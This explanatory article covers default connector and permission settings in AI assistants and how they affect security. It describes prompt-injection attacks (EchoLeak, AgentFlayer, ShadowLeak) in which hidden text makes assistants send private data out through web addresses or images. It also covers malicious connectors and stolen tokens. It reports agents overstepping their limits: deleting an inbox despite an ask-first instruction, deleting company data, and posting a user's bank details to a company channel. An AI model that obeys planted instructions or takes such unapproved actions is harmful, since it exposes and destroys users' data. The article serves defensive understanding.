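# Default settings for third-party app access in AI assistants and their security effects

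## What settings decide whether an AI assistant can reach other apps?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot can work with data in other services, for example by searching a mailbox, reading files in cloud storage or posting in a workplace chat. The software that links an assistant to another service is called a connector, although suppliers also call it an app, plugin, extension or integration. A connection is a link that a user or administrator has authorised for a particular account. Companies and universities usually buy an assistant as a workspace, a shared account whose administrators can change settings for all members. Microsoft calls its equivalent a tenant.

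At least six settings control an assistant's access to a file. Different people control these settings, and their defaults, meaning their states before any user or administrator changes them, vary. The common descriptions "on by default" and "off by default" are therefore ambiguous. For example, a connector can be on for a whole company even though no employee has linked an account to it. An employee can also have a working connection that lets the assistant read files but not change them. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) advises customers against treating app access as a single toggle.

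### First-party and third-party access

When Gemini reads a Gmail inbox, the access is first-party because Google runs both the assistant and the mailbox. Google alone decides what Gemini can reach and which controls customers get. When ChatGPT reads a file in Google Drive, the access is third-party. OpenAI and Google each have their own controls, and either company's settings can block the request. The outside app is Google Drive in ChatGPT's settings and ChatGPT in Google's.

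By default, Google trusts most of its own apps in the administrator console for Workspace, its package of email, storage and office software for organisations. The console lists the permissions that each outside app has requested, but has no such list for Google's own apps, which can use permissions internal to Google.

The common standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have all adopted it, according to an Anthropic announcement reported by TechInformed. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's own count (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol defines how an assistant finds and uses a connector's functions,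 but it cannot enforce a user's consent, so each product has its own consent settings.

### Alice asks for a summary

Alice's company has a ChatGPT workspace and keeps its files in Google Drive. She asks ChatGPT to summarise a project plan stored there.

The first setting that can stop Alice is availability, which decides whether workspace members may use a connector at all. Her company's ChatGPT administrator controls it. If the administrator never changes it, OpenAI's default applies, which varies by plan. OpenAI's undated help page *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists the default as "on" for ChatGPT Business and "off" for Enterprise and Edu, with selected exceptions in new workspaces. In Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must enable a connector before members can use it, according to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*,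 and enabling it does not yet give anyone access to data. For ChatGPT, OpenAI packages connectors inside plugins, which can also contain written instructions for carrying out a task. Plugins and connectors have separate controls, so Alice may have the plugin installed and still be unable to use the Drive connector inside it.

In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, administrators can narrow access by role, for example by giving one group of employees Google Drive and another the note-taking service Notion. If nobody has set up custom roles, the workspace-wide setting applies to everyone. Administrators of ChatGPT Business can only switch a connector on or off for the whole workspace.

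Next, Alice herself chooses to connect Google Drive, and ChatGPT sends her to a Google page where she signs in. This process uses OAuth, a standard that allows a user to let one service act on their account in another without sharing the password. Google shows her the permissions, called scopes, that OpenAI has requested. If she accepts, Google issues OpenAI a token, a credential that works only within those scopes. OpenAI encrypts the token in storage and keeps it out of the text that the model processes, which makes it harder for an attacker to trick the model into revealing it. If Alice never signs in, ChatGPT normally has no connection to Google Drive and cannot open the file, whatever settings the administrators have switched on.

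Some connectors do not require each user to sign in individually, which matters to anyone who relies on that step as a safeguard. A beta feature for Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans lets a company authorise a connector once, and members inherit access the first time they log in. A custom Claude connector can use a shared credential, which lets it reach everything that credential can, including material that an individual member could not open alone. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* also lists connectors that need no individual sign-in or that use a connection an administrator manages.

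The scopes on Google's page can be much wider than Alice's request to summarise one document. In Google's table of Drive scopes, the narrow one, `drive.file`, covers only the specific files that a person uses with the app. The scope `drive.readonly` covers viewing and downloading every file in the person's Drive, and `drive` adds editing, creating and deleting. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts both of the wide ones in its most sensitive class. But `drive.file` is a poor fit for an assistant that has to find "the latest project plan" somewhere in Alice's Drive, because the assistant needs to search files she has never opened with it. Even with a wide scope, ChatGPT can open only the files that her connected Google account can open, though an employee who has been at a company for ten years may have access to a great many.

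### The other administrator

Alice's consent may still not be enough, because the company that runs the app also provides administrator controls. A Google Workspace administrator, who may not be the ChatGPT administrator, can mark an outside app as trusted, limit it to unrestricted services, limit it to named scopes, or block it. The administrator can also restrict a list of high-risk scopes in Gmail, Drive and Chat, which includes `drive` and `drive.readonly`.

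If no one has configured ChatGPT in the Google console, Google's default applies. Users can sign in to any third-party app, and the app can request any data that the organisation has not restricted. Schools face additional limits. If an administrator later changes a service to restricted, Google immediately revokes the tokens of apps that nobody has marked as trusted, and those apps stop working.

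Some actions in ChatGPT's connectors for Outlook, Teams and SharePoint do not work until an administrator of Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, grants the permissions they need for the whole organisation. The administrator can drop optional permissions while preparing the request in ChatGPT, but on Microsoft's final screen can only accept or cancel the request as a whole.

A ChatGPT administrator can enable an action that needs a scope blocked in Google's settings. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* says that a user may then get an authorisation error, either when connecting or when trying the action. To fix it, either the Google administrator has to approve the scope or the ChatGPT administrator has to turn the action off, each from their own console.

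### What the assistant may do, and when it must ask

Once an app is connected, the list of permitted actions determines what ChatGPT can do through it. OpenAI sorts actions into read actions, such as searching for a file, and write actions, which create, change, send or delete something. Alice's summary needs only read actions. The workspace administrator can allow either group or pick individual actions, though some connectors don't offer this choice. If the administrator changes nothing, the list follows the supplier's default for the plan. A connector can be on while some of its actions are off. Anthropic lets owners set each action or group of actions to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members cannot override the choice.

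OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators limit the values that an action accepts. For instance, a company can allow the assistant to send email only to addresses at approved domains. The limit still applies if the assistant follows a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in an email or document.

The last setting is the approval prompt, with which an assistant asks the user for permission before it reads from an app or acts in it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options, from strictest to most permissive: "Always ask", which covers reading as well as writing, "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". The administrator chooses the option in a workspace, and the user chooses it on a personal account. The default is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's examples of actions that can need extra review include sending messages,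 editing files and sharing sensitive personal information, so by default ChatGPT will probably read Alice's project plan without asking her.

OpenAI's documents differ on whether ChatGPT always prompts the user before a write action. In its June 2026 whitepaper, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT requires the user's confirmation before any external write action. According to the newer help page, which is the better guide to the current product, higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied", and some settings let supported actions run without a prompt. The prompt setting also does not cover Workspace Agents, which members of a ChatGPT workspace build to carry out set tasks. Each agent has its own approval controls, which its builder sets.

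Changing the prompt setting doesn't affect what the assistant can reach. If Alice switches to "Always ask", OpenAI still holds a token for her Drive, and she has to disconnect the account to withdraw access.

An assistant also needs a way to tell harmless actions from risky ones. The Model Context Protocol lets the maker of a connector label each function as read-only or destructive, and assistants most often use the labels to decide when to show a prompt. By default, an assistant should assume that an unlabeled function can change things, possibly destructively. But many connectors ship without labels, and assistants vary in how strictly they apply this assumption, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in March. Prompts based on labels also depend on the maker's honesty. The maintainers pointed out that a dishonest maker can label a function read-only and have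 it delete files anyway.

### Actions and connectors that arrive later

Suppliers keep adding actions to connectors, so a workspace also needs a rule for those added after the administrator's original choice. ChatGPT lets administrators enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. Administrators can easily set this rule without noticing. According to the June whitepaper, selecting all read actions also enables future read actions, and selecting both reads and writes enables all future actions of either kind. Choosing "Disable new actions" later affects only actions that OpenAI adds after that.

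OAuth partly restricts new actions. A new action may need a scope that Alice has not granted, in which case she has to reconnect before she can use it. If her existing grant covers the action, Google has no reason to ask her again. Someone who accepted the full `drive` scope to edit documents has, as far as Google is concerned, already agreed to an action that deletes them.

ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu generally keep new connectors off until an administrator reviews them, while ChatGPT Business turns them on by default. The maker of a connector from outside a supplier's directory can change it after a company has approved it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that such changes to functions or data access often need no new approval, and that users are often unaware of them. In one demonstration the agency cites, a malicious connector showed a harmless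 instruction at installation, then replaced it with a harmful one after its second use, which exposed the user's WhatsApp messages. OpenAI lists administrator approval of new or modified functions among its safeguards for custom connectors.

### Empty lists and personal accounts

Some settings are lists, and an administrator can't tell from an empty list whether it allows or blocks access, even within one product. ChatGPT has a list of email domains whose accounts members may connect. If that list is empty, members can connect accounts from any domain, so an employee could link a private Google Drive to the company's workspace. Some Enterprise workspaces also have a list of the shared drives that ChatGPT may read. Saving that list empty blocks every shared drive, though personal files under "My Drive" have their own switch. For Microsoft Teams, clearing ChatGPT's lists of teams removes the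 restrictions those lists imposed.

The reverse case is more serious for an employer. Alice could sign in to a personal ChatGPT account and connect her work Drive from there. Her company's availability setting, role restrictions and list of permitted actions would not apply, because they exist only in the company workspace. Only Google's administrator control would still apply, and by default it lets her proceed. To block such connections for supported connectors, an Enterprise customer has to ask OpenAI to turn on a restriction. Verifying ownership of the company's email domain does not turn it on, and the restriction does not remove connections that employees have already made. Anthropic offers a similar restriction to owners of Claude Enterprise plans.

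Suppliers give these controls different labels. In generic terms they are:

| Setting | Who sets it | What it controls | If nobody touches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability setting | Workspace administrator | Whether members may use a connector | The supplier's default for the plan applies, on or off |
| Role restriction | Workspace administrator, on plans that offer it | Which members may use the connector | The workspace-wide setting applies to everyone |
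| OAuth sign-in and scopes | The user | Which account the assistant can use, and for what | No connection, unless the connector needs no individual sign-in |
| App provider's administrator consent | Administrator of the other service | Whether the assistant may have the scopes it requests | Depends on the provider: users may consent alone, or the action may not work |
| Permitted actions | Workspace administrator | What the assistant can read or change through the connector | The supplier's default for the plan and connector applies |
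| Approval prompt | Workspace administrator, or the user on a personal account | When the assistant must ask first | The supplier's default applies, and may let low-risk actions run without a prompt |
| Rule for new actions | Workspace administrator | Whether later additions switch on by themselves | An earlier choice to allow all actions may admit them |
| Allowed-account list | Workspace administrator | Which email domains' accounts members may connect | An empty list may admit every domain |
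| Content restriction | Workspace administrator | Which drives, sites or teams the assistant can read | An empty list may block everything or restrict nothing |
| Restriction on outside workspaces | The organisation, on plans that offer it | Whether staff can connect work accounts to a personal assistant account | Staff can connect them if the app provider's settings allow it |

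## Why does the starting setting matter for security?

A default affects security only to the extent that people leave it unchanged. Suppose a supplier offers the same connector to many workspaces. If the connector is on by default and a share *d* of administrators turn it off, members can use it in 1 − *d* of workspaces. If it is off by default and a share *u* of administrators turn it on, members can use it in *u* of workspaces. The difference in the share of workspaces where members can use the connector is therefore 1 − *d* − *u*.

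Suppose administrators turn the connector off in 5% of workspaces where it starts on (*d*), and turn it on in 5% of workspaces where it starts off (*u*). The connector is then available in 95% of workspaces if it starts on and 5% if it starts off. With the same product and administrators, the supplier's choice to start it on makes it available in nineteen times as many workspaces. If *u* rises to 60% while *d* stays at 5%, the connector is available in 95% or 60% of workspaces, depending on the default. The default then determines availability in 35 of every 100 workspaces, and administrators' preferences determine it in the other 65. If *d* and *u* added up to 100%, the default would not affect how many workspaces had the connector available.

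These percentages are illustrative, and only data can show how often administrators change such settings. The value of *u* is probably much higher for a connector that staff keep asking for, such as Google Drive, than for one few people have heard of.

### From availability to exposure

An available connector normally exposes nothing until somebody signs in, so the arithmetic needs another figure, the share of members who connect.

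It is probably wrong to multiply both availability figures by the same share, because administrators who make the effort to turn on a connector tend to work in places where people want to use it. Suppose that all workspaces are the same size and that 60% of them have a real use for the connector. In those workspaces, 30% of members will sign in if they can, while in the other 40% of workspaces, only 5% of members will. Suppose also that the administrators who turn the connector off work where few people want it, and that those who turn it on work where many do.

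| | If *u* = 5% | If *u* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Workspaces with the connector available, starting on | 95% | 95% |
| Workspaces with the connector available, starting off | 5% | 60% |
| Members who have connected an account, starting on | 19.75% | 19.75% |
| Members who have connected an account, starting off | 1.5% | 18% |

With *u* at 60%, a gap of 35 points in availability shrinks to less than two points in connected accounts, because nearly everyone who wanted the connector gets it either way. With *u* at 5%, the default still matters a great deal: about 20% of members connect under one and 1.5% under the other. In general, the default's effect on connected accounts is the share of workspaces whose administrators would leave the setting alone either way, multiplied by the share of members there who would sign in. (This assumes that switching the connector on does not itself persuade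 more staff to use it. An announcement or a training session might well do so.)

Counting members understates the problem for an organisation, because an attacker who wants a company's files may need only one connected account with wide access. If each of 200 employees independently has a 5% chance of connecting, the expected number of connections is ten, and the chance that nobody connects is less than one in 25,000. With 20 employees, the chance that nobody connects is about 36%. Making a connector available in a sizeable company therefore almost guarantees that someone will link an account to it, even if hardly anyone cares about it. The 35-point gap applies almost in full to whether a company has any way in at all.

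Two things complicate this calculation. First, some access needs no individual sign-in, because the supplier owns both the assistant and the mailbox or because an administrator has authorised the connection for everybody. The share who connect is then effectively 100%, so everyone who has the connector available is exposed. Second, an employee who finds the Drive connector missing at work may link the work Drive to a personal ChatGPT account, where the employer's settings don't apply. The figure *u* leaves out such connections, so it can make an "off" default look safer than it is. The employer may also be unable to see them, since OpenAI can supply records of app requests and account connections only to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces.

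### Four routes to harm

The best-known route is prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and whatever the assistant has fetched, such as an email or a web page, as one body of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from the fetched material. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into a document and getting the assistant to read it. The attacker does not need the victim's password or direct access to their account. If the assistant follows the planted instructions, it acts with the victim's permissions. OpenAI tests, monitors and restricts access to reduce the risk, but acknowledges on its help page that these measures do not eliminate it.

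Connections increase this risk because they give an attacker more places to leave instructions, and an assistant that follows those instructions has access to more apps and data.

A malicious or compromised connector is a more direct route. The connector handles the data that passes between the assistant and the app, so its maker can copy that data without deceiving the model. The maker can also write function descriptions that mislead the model, as in the WhatsApp demonstration that the US National Security Agency cited. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported an actual case, an unofficial connector for the email delivery service Postmark. After fifteen releases that worked properly, its developer added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an outside address. People who checked the connector when they installed an earlier release would have found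 nothing malicious. OpenAI doesn't verify custom apps, and advises customers to add one only if they know and trust the underlying application.

An attacker can also steal stored access tokens without tricking the model. A thief who copies a token from the assistant's supplier or the connector's maker can present it directly to the app. The approval prompts and lists of permitted actions that an administrator set up in the assistant don't stop the thief, who never goes through the assistant. Only the token's scopes and the app provider's own controls still limit what the thief can take. A token can also remain valid after its owner stops using the connector, so somebody who tried one once in March and forgot about it may still be exposed in August.

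Finally, the assistant can make a mistake without any attacker involved, such as posting a message in the wrong channel or deleting files that its user wanted to keep. The harm depends on which write actions the assistant can perform and whether anyone can undo them.

Keeping a connector off by default protects against all four routes, because if nobody has connected an account, there is no token to steal and the assistant can't delete files by mistake. The other settings protect against some routes more than others. Removing write actions prevents many mistakes but does little about a stolen token with wide scopes. Narrow scopes help with both problems.

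### Private data, outside content and a way out

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data when an assistant combines access to private data, exposure to text the attacker can write, and a way to send information out. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

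This kind of theft works only if the assistant can read private data, processes outside text, and can send information out. If it reads Alice's private files but no outside text, an attacker has nowhere to plant instructions. If it reads hostile web pages but has no private data, an attacker may corrupt its answer but can't steal anything confidential. If it reads both but can't send anything out, the secret may appear in Alice's chat window, where only she sees it.

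Some connections supply more than one of the three:

| Connection or feature | Private data | Text an outsider can write | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, reading only | Yes | Yes, anyone can write to the address | No |
| Email, reading and sending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File storage, reading only | Yes | Yes, if outsiders can share files with the user | No |
| Calendar, reading and inviting | Yes | Yes, through invitations | Yes, through invitations |
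| Workplace chat, reading and posting | Yes | Yes, if the workspace has outside guests | Yes, if outside guests can read the channel |
| Web browsing | No | Yes | Yes, through the addresses it requests |

Limiting a connector to read actions doesn't prevent every leak. A web address can carry extra text, and whoever runs the site can see that text in the site's logs. An attacker can therefore steal a secret by getting the assistant to add it to the address of a page on the attacker's site and open that page, which counts as a read action. The secret also leaks if a chat window loads an image from an address that contains it. If approval prompts appear only before write actions, the user may never see one.

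The risk of a connection therefore also depends on which other features are on. Suppose Alice has connected her email for reading only. Her assistant has private data and regularly receives text from strangers, but it has no way to send data out. She then turns on web browsing, which involves none of her private data and looks harmless in a list of settings. Browsing gives the assistant a way to send data out, so the two features together supply all three ingredients.

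An administrator who approves connectors one at a time can miss risks that come from combining them, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three connectors make three pairs, and ten make 45. Most pairs will be harmless, but when a supplier turns connectors on by default, members who sign in to more than one create combinations that nobody has reviewed.

The "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out) is a test for data theft only. An attacker can destroy files without a way to send data out if the assistant reads outside text and has a connector that can delete. With that connector, the assistant could also delete files by mistake, without reading any outside text.

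### Attacks on connected mail and files

The attacks researchers disclosed in 2025 closely fit the trifecta. They differ more in how the assistant got its access, which determines whether a different default would have helped.

Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix in May and the researchers published their findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An attacker needed only to send an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot ran its normal search of the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and could retrieve the attacker's email. Text planted in that email then caused Copilot to take confidential material from the rest of what it had retrieved and put it in a web address.

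The attack that Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* chained together bypasses of several of Microsoft's defences, including its classifier for planted instructions and its redaction of links. It was also "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Aim Security gave the EchoLeak flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack and that customers didn't need to do anything further. EchoLeak shows that such an attack was possible against a widely used product, but not that any company lost data.

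In EchoLeak, no one had connected a third-party app. Copilot could read Microsoft mail and files by default for anyone with a licence, so switching off every outside connector would not have prevented the attack. If Microsoft had shipped Copilot without that access, customers who left it off would have been safe from EchoLeak. But most would presumably have turned it on, because an office assistant needs it to work with their mail and files, so *u* would have been close to 100%. A narrower default looks more useful: Copilot could have left mail from outside senders out of its searches unless an administrator chose otherwise. That would have removed this entry point with less loss of function for users, although an attacker might still have found another, such as a shared document.

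ChatGPT users have to connect their accounts themselves. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a summer 2025 attack on a ChatGPT user who had linked Google Drive. The attacker hid instructions in a document, in white text too small to notice, and waited for the victim to upload it for a summary. Instead of summarising it, ChatGPT searched the connected Drive for API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach other services, and put them into the address of an image. When the chat window loaded the image, it sent the keys to the attacker's logs.

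OpenAI had foreseen part of this, so ChatGPT checked whether an image's address was safe before showing the image. This blocked the researchers' first attempt, but they succeeded by hosting the image on a large commercial cloud service whose addresses passed the check. Zenity Labs also called this attack zero-click, although the victim had to upload the file. People often upload files from strangers, however, and after the upload the victim had nothing to approve or refuse. Zenity Labs added that a dishonest employee could plant such text in documents that colleagues already trust.

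The attack required the victim to have linked Drive, which was the user's choice. Making Drive unavailable by default would have prevented the attack in every workspace where the administrator left that setting unchanged, but not where the administrator had turned Drive on for good reasons. Removing write actions would not have helped, since ChatGPT wrote nothing to Drive. Narrower scopes might have helped by keeping ChatGPT from looking for keys elsewhere in the Drive, but they would also have restricted ordinary searches.

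Radware's *ShadowLeak* did not require an upload. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that writes reports from many sources, when a user had connected Gmail and the agent could browse the web. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the day's mail, the agent read that email with the others, collected personal details from the inbox and sent them out in a web request.

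In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's own servers, so no stolen data crossed the affected organisation's network, and Radware judged the leak nearly impossible for the organisation to detect. In Zenity's attack, the victim's device loaded the image, which gave a company watching its own network at least some chance of noticing. Radware tested ShadowLeak on Gmail but said the method could reach any data source connected to ChatGPT. Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

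This attack needed both Gmail access and web browsing. The user had to connect Gmail, which provided the private data and the attacker's text, but browsing, which provided a way to send the data out, came with the agent. An "off" default for the Gmail connector would have protected workspaces that left it off. A default that stopped the agent from opening arbitrary web addresses while it was working with private mail would have been more useful to people who wanted their mail summarised, because it would have blocked this attack without removing the connector.

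OpenAI and Microsoft have fixed all three flaws or added defences against them, so a workspace that uses the same connectors today isn't open to these exact methods. But each attack got past an existing defence or used a path that the supplier had not guarded. Keeping unused accounts unconnected by default protects them from such attacks even when nobody has foreseen the method.

### Stolen tokens

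The largest known theft in this area used stolen OAuth tokens and involved no prompt injection. Drift, from the American company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of them had linked it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Google's threat intelligence team reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen Drift's tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud credentials that would give them further access. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products, were among those that confirmed losing data.

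Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google then found that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token they had stored in Drift as compromised.

Although Drift is not a general assistant like ChatGPT, the case is relevant because in both, one company holds working tokens for the accounts of many others. The attackers did not need to interact with Drift's chat agent, and their method would have worked on any software with stored tokens. These criminals took data from hundreds of organisations, whereas the better-publicised 2025 prompt injection attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT were researchers' demonstrations.

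Each victim had set up the link between Drift and Salesforce itself, because it wanted leads from its website to arrive in its customer records. If Salesforce had blocked outside apps until an administrator approved them, most of these customers would have approved Drift. Blocking by default would therefore have prevented little, except where a company had stopped using Drift but never removed the link. Narrower scopes would have protected customers better, as would tokens that expire when unused or that work only from the holder's own servers.

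A breach at Vercel, an American company that hosts websites, is a better test of defaults. Vercel disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had reached some of its internal systems through Context.ai, a small supplier of AI tools. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but according to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its AI office product with a work account and granted it broad permissions in Google Workspace. Attackers broke into Context.ai and used that access to take over the employee's Google account. From there they got into Vercel's systems, where they could read some customers' credentials.

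One employee was able to grant this wide access alone. Context.ai said that Vercel's settings appeared to have allowed it, as Google Workspace does by default. Under the opposite default, the request would have gone to an administrator, who might still have approved it. But a request from one person for an unfamiliar product with sweeping permissions is among the easiest to refuse. Of the cases here, this is the one in which a stricter default would most likely have prevented the harm.

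The setting was in Google's console rather than in any AI assistant, so Vercel could have switched off every connector in its own approved assistant and still suffered the same breach. The 5% in the worked example is large enough to matter in a company of this kind, because when several hundred employees can each link a work account to any AI product they come across, at least one very likely will.

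### When the assistant gets it wrong

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, gave an AI agent access to both his bank account and his company's Slack. The agent, a Grok Bot "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, posted his personal bank balances in the company's executive channel under his name, with a detailed breakdown of his spending on a home gym. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reproduces part of the later exchange, in which the agent admitted the mistake and offered to delete the post if it was still up.

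In *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, Ancell (2026) traced the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer, which suggests that an agent doing company work could reach material from a private task. Bank access and Slack access were each reasonable for the job Mac had in mind. The leak came from having both in one place, much as in the trifecta, although nobody had attacked Mac.

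Mac had made both connections deliberately, so having them off by default would not have prevented the post. Defaults that control what happens after a user connects an app might have prevented it. The product could have kept the personal and company agents' data separate unless Mac merged it, or held any message to a shared channel until he approved it. Requiring approval would have worked only if he had read the draft before agreeing.

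Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune in February that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told it to ask before acting, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. She had tried the same arrangement on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Yue later explained that her real inbox was so much larger that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to keep going, which caused it to lose her instruction.

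Yue's instruction was only text in the agent's working memory, with no more force than any other text there, and it could disappear. If she had connected the mailbox with read-only access, Google's servers would have refused the deletions whether or not the instruction was still in the agent's memory. Again the user had chosen the connection, so an "off" default would not have mattered, but a read-only default would have blocked the deletions, at least until she wanted the agent to start archiving emails.

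The accountancy body ICAEW has collected further examples, including one in which the AI programming tool Cursor deleted a company's data while the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, watched, unable to stop it. When asked why, the tool replied that it had broken its own rule against destructive commands. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, since a model's explanation of its actions is just more generated text. But the written rule did not prevent the deletion, and having a person watch did not help once the command had run.

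These three incidents cannot show how often such mistakes happen, and two of them became known because the people involved were willing to embarrass themselves in public. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) reported a broader claim in October. Sources at several banks said they had seen AI agents in customers' accounts act independently of the customers' instructions. The sources are unnamed bank employees, and a bank may find it hard to tell whether an agent ignored its instructions or a customer gave bad ones.

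If the claim is right, connector defaults may have little to do with it. An agent that operates a web browser can log in to a bank with the customer's own password or continue a session the customer has already logged in to, so it needs no connector or OAuth grant. The bank would have no scope to narrow, an employer or supplier would have no availability setting to switch off, and the agent's activity would look much like the customer's in the bank's systems.

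## What are the defaults in workplace plans?

The four main suppliers of AI assistants each set different defaults for workplace plans. A Claude workspace has no connectors until an owner adds them. Microsoft turns on Microsoft 365 Copilot's connectors to outside services after giving administrators seven days to object. Google turns on Gemini's access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Drive. ChatGPT's default depends on the plan and, for Enterprise customers, on when the company opened its workspace, because OpenAI changed the default in the summer of 2026 for new workspaces only.

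OpenAI publishes dated release notes, so its defaults are the easiest to date. The dates for the other suppliers are less precise, so administrators should check those settings in their own console before relying on them.

| Setting | Product and plan | Starting state | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | ChatGPT Enterprise, older workspaces | Off | November 2025 to at least July 2026 |
| Availability | ChatGPT Enterprise, new workspaces | A selected set on, others generally off | In OpenAI's help page by 7 September 2026 |
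| Availability | ChatGPT Business | On | Since at least November 2025 |
| Availability | Claude Team and Enterprise | Off until an owner adds the connector | Undated help page |
| Availability | Microsoft 365 Copilot, outside ("federated") connectors | On after a seven-day review window | Before late 2026 |
| Availability | Gemini, Google's own Workspace apps | On | Since April 2025 |
| Write actions | ChatGPT Enterprise and Business, Google and Microsoft apps | Off | 13 March 2026 |
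| Write actions | ChatGPT Business, combined Google Drive app | New actions on | Since 25 March 2026 |
| Approval prompts | ChatGPT workspaces | Reads without asking, asks before important actions | Since 8 June 2026 |
| Approval prompts | Microsoft 365 Copilot, write actions | Asks, but users can dismiss the prompt for good | Late 2026 |
| Connectors added later | ChatGPT Enterprise | Generally off | Current help page |
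| Connectors added later | ChatGPT Business | On | Current help page |
| Connectors added later | Claude Team and Enterprise | Off until an owner adds them | Undated help page |
| Connectors added later | Microsoft 365 Copilot, federated connectors | On after the review window | Before late 2026 |

### OpenAI's change for new Enterprise workspaces

In late 2025, ChatGPT connectors were off by default for Enterprise and on by default for Business, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). On 24 November, OpenAI added connectors built by partners such as Stripe, Vercel and Monday.com. OpenAI had reviewed these connectors, but they were still off by default for Enterprise. It restated the Enterprise default twice in December, when it redesigned the settings page and opened a directory of apps.

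The June 2026 whitepaper announced a different default for new Enterprise workspaces. From that summer, they would start with a set of OpenAI's "most popular, enterprise-ready apps" already on. The release notes have no entry for the change, so its exact date is unclear. *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the Malay edition of OpenAI's help page for administrators, still gave the old rule in a copy from 22 July. A copy of OpenAI's page from 7 September gave the new one. OpenAI therefore updated its documentation during those seven weeks, but it may have changed the product earlier, so a workspace opened in July could have started with either default.

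OpenAI has not listed the apps on its help page or in its release notes. Google Drive and Slack are obvious guesses. To find out, a company has to wait until it has bought a workspace, where an administrator can open the Plugins page and filter the list by status.

The new default leaves existing workspaces as they were. Two companies on the same plan can therefore have different apps on if one signed up in May and the other in October, even if neither has changed a setting. An auditor can't work out a company's starting state just from knowing that it has ChatGPT Enterprise. The change could also be large. In the earlier worked example, which uses made-up figures, moving a connector into the starting set would raise its availability among new workspaces from 60% to 95%.

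OpenAI advises administrators to review the list of apps before they let other people in. However, its *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart* warns that automatic account creation may already be on in a new workspace. If it is, employees can join by signing in with a work address once an administrator applies the company's verified email domain, and they may start using apps before the administrator has reviewed them.

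The new starting set does not apply to ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI gives no reason, but patient data is a likely one. American hospitals need a contract called a Business Associate Agreement with a supplier that handles patient data for them, and that agreement may not cover an outside app. When an administrator enables an app in a healthcare-related workspace, OpenAI may show a warning about health information. Accepting the warning does not change the agreement or authorise the app to process patient data. If apps were on by default, they would be available without anyone having to read the warning.

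The exception is for Healthcare workspaces, but some hospitals use an ordinary Enterprise workspace that OpenAI has set up for American health-privacy rules. OpenAI's wording doesn't clearly cover those workspaces, so these hospitals should assume that the starting set applies until they have checked.

### Availability at the other suppliers

On its Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic still requires an owner to add each connector, including newly released ones, before members can use it. OpenAI has partly dropped this requirement. After an owner adds a connector, each member normally signs in to their own account.

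Claude's request feature, which lets members ask the owner to add a connector, is on by default in the Team plan and off by default in Enterprise. The feature doesn't give anyone access by itself, but it probably raises the share of owners who turn a connector on (*u* in the earlier arithmetic), because they hear from someone who wants it. An Enterprise owner who never enables requests may hear about demand only through the company's own help desk, or not at all.

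Claude also has desktop extensions, which run on an employee's computer and can reach local files and programs. Their controls are separate from those for connectors that run over the internet, so members may have extensions even if the owner has added no connectors. The owner needs to check the extension settings separately.

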